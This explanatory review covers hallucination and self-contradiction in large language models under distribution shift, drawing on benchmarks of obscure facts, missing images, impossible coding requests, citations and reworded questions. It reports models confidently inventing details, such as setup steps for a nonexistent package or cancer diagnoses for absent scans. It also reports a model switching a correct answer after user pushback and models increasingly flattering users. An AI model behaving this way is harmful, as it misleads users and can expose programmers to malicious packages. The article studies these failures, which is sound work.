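# Hallucination and Contradiction in Large Language Models Under Distribution Shift: Fundamental or Fixable?

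## What hallucination, contradiction and distribution shift mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. LLMs underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Their output sometimes contains plausible falsehoods presented as fact, which researchers call hallucination, or two answers that cannot both be true, which is contradiction. Both failures are more likely under distribution shift, when the input is unlike the text the model learned from. Researchers disagree about whether better engineering can remove these failures or whether they are inherent in the technology, and a fair part of the disagreement comes from using the same words in different senses.

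*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, opens with a small test in which the researchers asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The researchers had in mind the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the letters, and either would have been a good response to an acronym without context.

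### How a model comes by its answers

Training starts with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("DEEPSEEK" might become D, EEP, SEE and K), and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris". Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage:

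p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Such a model therefore has a probability for any passage, true or false, and it writes by picking one token after another.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers fit the model to a very large body of text in this way. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language, with no statement marked true or false. A pretrained model given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will supply a date, whether or not that particular date was anywhere in the text, because a date usually follows such words.

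Post-training covers the later stages that turn this text-completer into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers then adjust the model towards the preferred ones.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance, and a model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% probability are true. A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers, for example by giving 25% to every option on a test with four options per question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

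Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. When a model can abstain, there are two ways to measure how often it is wrong on factual questions. If it answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its error rate is 10%, the wrong answers as a share of all questions. Its conditional hallucination rate is 25%, the wrong answers as a share of the 40 questions it did not get right. Some leaderboards call the second measure simply "hallucination rate", so two correct figures for the same model can differ widely.

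### Lies, copied errors and contradictions

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. "Fabrication" is a more exact word when the model invents a specific detail, such as a name, a date or a source.

A hallucination differs from a lie because it doesn't require a speaker who believes one thing and says another in order to mislead. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the real date is in autumn). These answers look like draws from a spread of possible dates, not like attempts to conceal a known one.

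A hallucination also differs from an error that the model has copied. Large corpora contain conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and pretrained models reproduce some of them. The two are hard to tell apart because both are confident and false, but they have different remedies. Correcting the corpus should remove a copied misconception. Presumably no document ever explained PGGB as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", so there was nothing to correct. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes models towards such inventions even when every sentence in the corpus is true.

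A contradiction is a pair of outputs from one model, or two parts of one output, that cannot both be true. At least one must be false, but the contradiction does not show which. The three birthdays given for Kalai contradict one another and are also wrong. A model can also be wrong without contradicting itself, as it would be if it answered 3 July every time.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) counts "logically contradictory" content as hallucination. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world or lack any evidence, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions, supplied material or the model's own earlier text. A conflict with the model's own earlier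 text is a contradiction. Keeping a separate word for it is useful because anyone can spot a contradiction by comparing outputs, whereas detecting a hallucination requires checking the output against the world.

Some of the theorems define hallucination in a way even further from its everyday meaning. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) set up a framework that others have since adopted. It treats any statement that the source of the training documents could produce as a "fact" and everything else as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) makes explicit that the framework has no notion of truth in the ordinary sense. For a model of Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, while a false statement in it would not. These theorists generally assume that the training text is free of errors, which brings their definition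 closer to the everyday one. That assumption matters when applying the theorems to real chatbots.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use (p_train ≠ p_test). Inputs like the training data are in-distribution, and inputs unlike it in some stated respect are out-of-distribution. Yang and colleagues give the standard division from statistics. In covariate shift, the questions change but the right answer to each stays the same, as when users start writing in a new dialect. In concept shift, the right answer to the same question changes. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, and it matters more for systems that sort inputs into categories than for chatbots.

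For language models it helps to be more concrete. Six kinds of shift matter most for hallucination and contradiction:

- Rare subjects, such as a person whose birthday appears in one obituary and nowhere else.
- Things that do not exist. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and ChatGPT explained it to her with plausible citations.
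- Events after the training data ends. Yang and colleagues' example is a model from before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain, when he has moved to Inter Miami.
- Missing inputs, as when a user asks for a summary of an attached contract and has forgotten to attach it.
- Unusual wording or language. Kalai and colleagues suggest "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as a question that training text may seldom contain and that trips some models. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns of abrupt drops in performance when the input moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon.
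- Longer or newly combined tasks: a document far longer than any in training, or two familiar skills in a combination that the examples never showed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, adds unfamiliar software tools and new laws.

These cases differ in how much shift they involve. "When was this person born?" is an ordinary question, even if the person is unfamiliar. The mathematical argument of Kalai and colleagues assumes that a model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and the model still errs on rare facts. They list distribution shift as a separate cause, which they expect to add further errors. So hallucination can occur without distribution shift, and failures on rare facts are not necessarily evidence that models fail on new kinds of input.

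Measuring a distribution shift requires comparing the text a model was trained on with the text it handles in use, and outsiders usually don't have the training text. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 developers an average of 41 points out of 100 for disclosure, and training data was among the areas where disclosure has stayed poor. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, even though both release their models' weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

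New laws have helped only a little so far. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to a California disclosure law with broad descriptions that left out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The European Union requires public summaries of training data and began enforcing the rule in August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also reports that the published summaries were very hard to find.

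When a model's training data is secret, a high benchmark score on supposedly new questions may mean that the model can handle unfamiliar questions, or that the data included something very similar.

Researchers have a few ways around this. One is to train a small model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then gave it typos, which would therefore be new to it. The drawback is that the result is only a toy model. Another way is to control only the last stage of training. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three open models on real chatbot queries from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on queries from another. On a similarity score where values near 0 mean a large shift, queries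 from different periods averaged 0.54 and queries from different places 0.05. The models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on matching queries. Another language model judged which answer was better overall, so this figure doesn't measure how often the answers were false. The study's measurements also left out the three models' pretraining data.

Two of the six kinds avoid the problem almost entirely. Events that happen after the last training document was written are new to the model regardless of what the corpus contained. Things the experimenter has just invented are also new to it, barring coincidence.

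### Four meanings of "fundamental"

OpenAI calls hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models" and later in the same post rejects the claim that they are inevitable. These statements may be consistent, because people use "fundamental" to make at least four different claims.

The most sweeping claim concerns computation: any computable system, whatever its design or training, must give false answers to some questions. This claim depends heavily on what counts as an answer, and in particular on whether a program that says "I don't know" to nearly everything is an exception.

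Kalai and Vempala make a narrower claim about calibrated next-token predictors. They argue that a calibrated model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, at a rate tied to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data (the singleton rate). A model could avoid this by not being calibrated.

Other researchers attribute the problem to the way current models learn from examples. Yang and colleagues write that even the largest models "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data". *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points to models that have trouble with a question after a simple change that was absent from their training. If this is the cause, calibration would not solve the problem, and a fix would require a different way of learning or a corpus with far fewer gaps.

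The weakest claim is that hallucination persists only under current scoring and training methods, which makes it "fundamental" in little more than the sense of being entrenched. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses gets a higher score. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

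One can hold several of these views at once. Kalai and colleagues, for example, think errors are unavoidable in a calibrated pretrained model but avoidable in the finished assistant. A proof that some errors must occur may also reveal very little about how many will. Kalai and Vempala remark that any model that gives every string of text some probability, as most do, will hallucinate with some probability. This is true whether the model errs once in a billion answers or once in five.

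"Fixable" is also ambiguous, because a fix can be in the model or in the system around it. The model is the trained network. The system is everything the user deals with, which may include a search engine, a calculator, a program that checks answers and rules about when to reply. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. In DeepSeek-R1 the fix is in the model, because its training leads it to write out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before the final answer. It went through the word letter by letter and reached 1.

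The 2026 paper also tests a procedure that puts a question to a model twice, has the same model judge whether the two answers agree, and returns "I don't know" if they do not. This leaves the network itself unchanged. The preprint describes an extreme case, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. That system never hallucinates, but it is hardly a language model. Most products fall somewhere in between. A search engine might well have found the Production Guild of Great Britain for all three chatbots, but with search switched off, the same models would be as likely as before to make something up.

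## Where models fabricate, how often, and whether the rate is falling

Published hallucination rates for language models range from about 1% to nearly 100%. Some of that spread exists because models handle some unfamiliar inputs far better than others. The rest comes from dividing the same wrong answers by different totals. Researchers have measured hallucination under at least four of the six kinds of shift: rare subjects, missing inputs, things that do not exist, and events after the training data ends.

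### Obscure facts

The most current figures for rare facts come from a single test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models may decline to answer any of them. The team works at Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and keeps a public leaderboard of the results.

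Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines three scores for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The "hallucination rate" is the conditional rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds points for right answers, deducts points for wrong ones and does neither for refusals.

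In June 2026 a post on a personal blog, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), listed conditional rates from this leaderboard: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5.5 was wrong 86% of the time. But Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy, then the highest of any model. That leaves 43% of the questions, and it answered 86% of those wrongly:

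0.43 × 0.86 ≈ 0.37

So GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 37% of all the questions. A model with the same accuracy but a conditional rate of 36%, like Opus 4.8's, would give a wrong answer to 15% of them (0.43 × 0.36).

Journalists make this mistake too. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but 4.2% is the conditional rate. The article also lists Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions (0.55 × 0.042). The conditional rate also depends on the model's settings. The leaderboard lists 4% for Carbon at medium reasoning effort, while Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% at high effort.

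The table compares five models. The last column is calculated, as are the two figures marked "derived", which come from net scores of 48 for Opus 5.5 and 67 for Fable 5.2.

| Model | Right | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version of the test) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 11% | 5% |
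| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% (derived) | 50% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% (derived) | 12% |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the leaderboard and the second-highest conditional rate in the table. It answers more questions correctly than the others, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, but when it lacks the answer it still guesses more than half the time. Whether it is a better choice than Carbon depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalized. With one point off for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon 54. With three points off they are about level, and with any heavier penalty Carbon is ahead.

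A low conditional rate doesn't mean a model knows much, either, since a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. In another snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Argon gets nearly half of these questions right and only about 2% wrong. That fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that errors from pretraining need not persist in the finished assistant. Even if errors on rare facts are "fundamental" in the statistical sense, a finished product evidently need not state them often, at least when the questions are short and direct.

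Models' false answers about obscure facts are often near misses. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked models for historical economic statistics. The models gave some recent figures precisely but did worse the further back the questions went. They tended to mix first-published figures with later revisions, and figures from one period with those from neighbouring periods. Such errors are harder to catch than wild guesses because they are close to the truth.

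### Images that are not there

When an image upload fails, the model receives a question about a picture it doesn't have. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom-0, a benchmark of such questions covering 20 categories of image, from medical scans to everyday scenes. The paper counts an answer as a "mirage" if the model describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that there is no image.

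Every leading model in the test produced mirages, meaning confident answers about images it had not been given, more than 60% of the time on average. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they received only the question. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark testing, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Some newer versions had higher rates than older ones. OpenAI had seen the same behaviour in 2025 in its model o3, which kept answering questions confidently after the company removed the images from a benchmark.

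The made-up details were often as specific as car number plates and expiry dates. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could easily be given a diagnosis of cancer.

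Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They use "hallucination" for false details added to a real task, such as an invented citation in an essay, whereas in a mirage the model has invented the input as well. A mirage is still a hallucination by the usual definition, but their distinction highlights that one false assumption at the start can make everything after it false, however careful the reasoning.

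Ordinary benchmarks don't detect the problem. The researchers ran four models on six widely used tests of visual understanding without supplying the images, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal scores. They also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, without the X-rays, it beat all the leading models and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently gives away many of the answers.

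Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In one condition they left the image out and said nothing about it, and in the other they told the model that there was no image and asked it to guess. It scored worse when told to guess, although it had no less information. They infer that explicit guessing puts a model into a more conservative mode of answering. If they are right, models can answer more cautiously, but a missing image alone does not prompt them to. Developers can train image models to decline questions when the image is missing, though that may not help with other kinds of missing input.

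### Code that cannot be written

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) did something similar for programming, using 270 requests that no correct program could satisfy as worded. Some conflicted with a theorem, such as a request to count exactly how many different items appear in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package that did not exist or misspelled the name of a real one. The paper paired these with 91 solvable requests that differed only by a small edit, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

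The requests went to 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 138. On the impossible requests, 54% of responses were made-up code and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest were sensible repairs, such as correcting the misspelled name. The worst model, CodeLlama 7B, fabricated on 90% of the requests and the best, MiniMax-M3, on 23%. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to solvable requests.

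Larger models did much better on some of these requests than on others:

| Size of model (parameters) | Impossible in theory | Plausible but non-existent | Non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The figures are the shares of requests on which the models fabricated, and the last column is a subset of the one before it. Dasu and colleagues conclude that scaling helps models recognize what is impossible but not what does not exist. A plausible explanation is that textbooks and lecture notes discuss famous impossibility results at length, so a larger model can learn more of them. But a package that nobody published does not appear in any corpus, so a model would have to detect its absence to refuse the request.

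DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, was asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that does not exist. It supplied an installation command, a list of configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it.

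The wording of a request considerably affected how often models fabricated. Dasu and colleagues wrapped each request in one of ten social settings. Models fabricated 64% of the time when the request began "For our internal docs" and 63% when it was part of modernising a service, compared with 44% for a "quick question" and 43% when the user was learning the language. Mentioning a deadline or a boss gave results in between, so pressure does not seem to explain the difference. Routine work may imply that somebody has already checked that the thing exists, while a question leaves that open.

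These framing figures are rough. Each request appeared in only one setting, so the comparison is between different requests, with 21 to 32 per setting. The researchers estimated the gap between the documentation setting and the two question settings at 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. However, the order of the settings stayed the same after they allowed for the type of request.

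The models were much better at spotting requests that looked odd. They fabricated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but on 94% of requests with a correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript package. The missing images follow the same pattern, since a question about an absent X-ray reads exactly like a question about a real one. In both cases, models seem to respond mostly to the request's familiar form rather than its unfamiliar substance. This fits poorly with the common view of distribution shift, in which the strangest inputs cause the most trouble.

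Writing out intermediate reasoning did not reliably prevent fabrication. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, fabricated on 68% of the requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size without such reasoning, fabricated on 37%. MiniMax-M3 never answered 28 of the 361 requests because it used its entire output allowance on reasoning. Overall, differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%.

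The study tested none of the leading closed models, so 54% is not an estimate for the current Claude, Gemini or GPT models. The figure also averages over requests that the researchers designed to trigger fabrication. A programmer who mostly makes solvable requests would see a far lower rate, since the models fabricated about 5% of the time on the solvable requests in the study.

### Events after the training cutoff

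A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Models invent things about the period after that date, and they also deny that real things from it exist.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models could pick out invented citations from lists that also contained genuine ones. All the models in the original test wrongly flagged a far larger share of genuine papers from 2024–2025 than of genuine papers from 2021–2023. In the worst-affected group, models called at least 59% of the recent genuine papers fake. They also appeared to get better at catching invented citations, but only because they were flagging nearly everything.

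The researchers later added five more models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data appears to run past August 2025, showed no such rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 25% of the recent papers, while Llama 4 Maverick and a large Qwen model did about as badly as the original group. This is decent evidence that the training cutoff is responsible, since the same papers are newer than some models' training data but not others'. It isn't conclusive, because the two models that showed no rise are also recent and come from the same company.

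Crane and colleagues found a related error with economic statistics. Models could often recall the release date of an individual figure, but across many statistical series, their answers implied that on a typical day they already had figures that no agency had yet released. So models sometimes get the limits of their knowledge wrong, either by treating unseen facts as non-existent or by treating unpublished facts as known.

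Newer training data fixes any particular case of outdated knowledge, but there will always be events later than the last document. The "fundamental" part here is a lack of information, which is also true of a printed encyclopedia. A model could still avoid making false statements about the missing period by saying that its information may be out of date.

### Whether the rate is falling

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to newer models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a citation, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary on the study also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading models' rate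 of fabricated citations as at or approaching zero.

Queen and Zou at Stanford retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including invented citations. They used 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line for each finding. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

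The three problems that grew are that models favour their own output when acting as judges, praise whatever the user seems to prefer, and pick some numbers far more often than others when asked for random ones. None of these is a fabrication of facts. But two findings about fabrication, hallucination in niche subjects and invented software packages, are in the "weakened" group rather than the "expired" one. Other researchers have also found high rates of fabrication in these two areas.

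News coverage of the study has made the decline sound faster than it was. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. That average can only cover the weaknesses that disappeared, and the same article reports that about 60% were still noticeable two years after publication.

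Fabricated citations have been accumulating in scientific papers and court cases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Voss cites a public tracker that listed 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

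This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou. Authors who published in 2025 used models from 2025 or earlier, and not always the best ones. More people also use these tools each year, so the number of fabrications can grow while the rate per answer falls. A running total of court cases can't fall, even if the rate does.

Research on hallucination also lags behind the models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an analysis of 1,845 published comparisons of language models, found that the tested models had a median age of 15.6 months at publication. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. Turner's example is a journal article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A high hallucination rate reported in a new journal article may therefore come from a model that few people still use.

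AA-Omniscience gives more recent results, which at first sight are very encouraging. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* adds that only four of 40 models had a positive score, and that the best had 13. A year later Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though Artificial Analysis has made the test harder by removing questions that most models had mastered.

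Most of that improvement seems to come from models answering more questions correctly rather than guessing less. The conditional rate for OpenAI's best model fell from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 50% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic's Opus line rose from 36% to 50% between versions 4.8 and 5.5, and its Fable line from 48% to roughly 57% between versions 5 and 5.2. Google's rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon. The change of questions between June and October probably explains little of this, because the conditional rate counts only the questions a model did not get right, so dropping one it had answered correctly makes no difference.

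OpenAI had reported a similar reversal in April 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini. According to their system card, a document on safety and performance, both models hallucinated more than the older o1 on a test about people. A stronger model can do worse on such a measure if it attempts more questions.

The error rate has nevertheless come down. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's, so it presumably at least matches Opus 5.5's 65%. If so, it is wrong on at most about 21% of questions, which makes it clearly safer than GPT-5.5 for questions like those in the test. When a question lies outside a model's knowledge, the response "I don't know" has become more likely in some model families and less likely in others.

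### Familiar tests and unfamiliar inputs

A falling average is good evidence about inputs like those in the test but weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because tests do not stay unfamiliar for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations meant to remain difficult for years are now "saturated in months". In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test from its main index for that reason and gave more weight to questions it keeps secret so that developers cannot tune models to them.

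Models seem unlikely to have memorised the answers to AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, net scores on the test's public and private parts had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done noticeably better on those.

But the private questions are the same type as the public ones. A model that has learned to decline short factual questions about law or medicine will do well on both parts, and neither part tests how it responds to a missing attachment or a fictional package. The low rates for Argon and Carbon are real achievements on one kind of input. Judging by the other tests, a model's rate can differ severalfold between kinds of request.

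The decline in invented citations raises a similar doubt. By 2026 they were well known in the field, courts had fined lawyers over them, and the prompts that Walters and Wilder used were three years old. Developers had good reason to fix this fault. Invented package names, which are less notorious, have declined less. Companies may be fixing the failures that people complain about without reducing the underlying tendency to fabricate.

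Progress may have been slower on false names supplied by the user because that task is harder, which would make the slower progress weak evidence about the effect of publicity. When a user asks for a literature review, the model can limit its citations to works it recalls reliably. But when a user asks for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", the request already contains the false name, and the model has to contradict the user to answer correctly. The figures above can't separate the two explanations, because the studies used different models and different kinds of prompt.

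A better test would use new inputs each time. Fictional packages suit this because a researcher can invent a new batch in an afternoon. Dasu and colleagues have published their 270 requests, so developers can now train on them, and a lower fabrication rate on those requests next year would be hard to interpret. A lower rate on names invented after the models were trained would be much better evidence that models had learned to recognize when something does not exist.

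## How models contradict themselves, and whether this is the same fault as fabrication

Missing knowledge explains a good deal of fabrication, including the invented instructions for "dotenv-vault-lite". Contradiction is harder to explain this way, because models also contradict themselves about things they evidently know. They do so in at least six ways:

- Within one answer or conversation. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reproduces a chat in which Claude 4.5 correctly picked Mars as the Red Planet. The user replied that most people disagree, and Claude switched to Venus. Small models in an experiment called DataAlchemy managed it in a single reply, reasoning correctly and then giving a wrong answer.
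- Between repeated samples of the same prompt, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.
- Between rewordings, as when a model solves a problem in one phrasing and fails it in another.
- Between languages, as when it gets a fact right in English and wrong in Swahili.
- Between producing an answer and judging it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something with several listed attributes, and then denied that it had all of them.
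- Between a relation and its reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

The last of these is a contradiction only if the model names somebody else or denies that she has a famous son. If it says "I don't know", it has a strange gap in its knowledge but has not contradicted itself.

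### Why separate answers need not agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace most of these failures to the way developers train models. The standard objective is to maximise

Σ log p(y | x)

summed over training examples, where x is an input and y the desired output. Each term scores one output against one input. No term compares the answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with the answer to "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?". Reinforcement learning usually has the same structure, with a reward for each answer on its own. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can still emerge if the training data cover enough cases. But nothing requires it, and if they are right the problem is "fundamental" only to current training methods.

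Randomness adds to the problem. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two samples agree if both give the first answer (0.36), both give the second (0.09) or both give the third (0.01). The chance that they disagree is therefore

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

So a model that prefers one answer by two to one over its nearest rival still contradicts itself more often than not.

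Developers can turn off sampling by making the model always choose its most probable option. Identical prompts then get identical answers, but rewording a prompt can change the probabilities. If the new wording shifts them to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, the second answer becomes the most probable, and the two wordings get conflicting answers every time. With sampling, they would conflict 61% of the time.

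In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, an early attempt to measure contradiction, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) asked four models to describe 30 people and things. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and the start of the claim, and had it write the sentence again. ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, then that he was born in 1960 (he was born in 1957). It contradicted 17.7% of its sentences this way, and GPT-4 contradicted 15.7%. An ordinary reader would see only one version of each sentence, so these figures don't measure how often the visible text contradicts itself.

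### The same question in other words

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions with randomness switched off. They took 2,781 questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, had GPT-4.1-mini reword each one several times, and discarded rewordings that were too similar to the original or changed its meaning.

Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy, but it did change the grades on individual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% right by majority vote across wordings. Its grade depended on the wording for 30% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 94% but had mixed grades on 15% of the questions.

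The SimpleQA figure only approximates the number of contradictions. Answers were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change in grade could come from an "I don't know", which doesn't contradict anything, while two different wrong answers got the same grade. The mathematics figure is a better measure, since a right number and a wrong one can't both be true, but it may be somewhat high because some rewordings may have changed the question. Human annotators agreed that the rewordings asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked. If 4% of rewordings were faulty, a question with five of them would have an 18% chance of including a bad one. Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after stricter checks, so faulty rewordings are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

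Larger models were more consistent, at least in mathematics. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of GSM8K questions with mixed grades fell from 48% at 0.6 billion parameters to 16% at 32 billion. Letting the models write out long reasoning reduced the inconsistency further but did not eliminate it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is weak evidence for the opposite. It gave 42 models open-ended prompts and scored how similar their responses were in meaning. The average was 0.821 for responses to the same prompt and slightly lower, 0.781, for responses to rewordings of it. But this kind of score is a poor test of factual agreement, because two biographies that differ only in the year of birth would presumably score as nearly identical.

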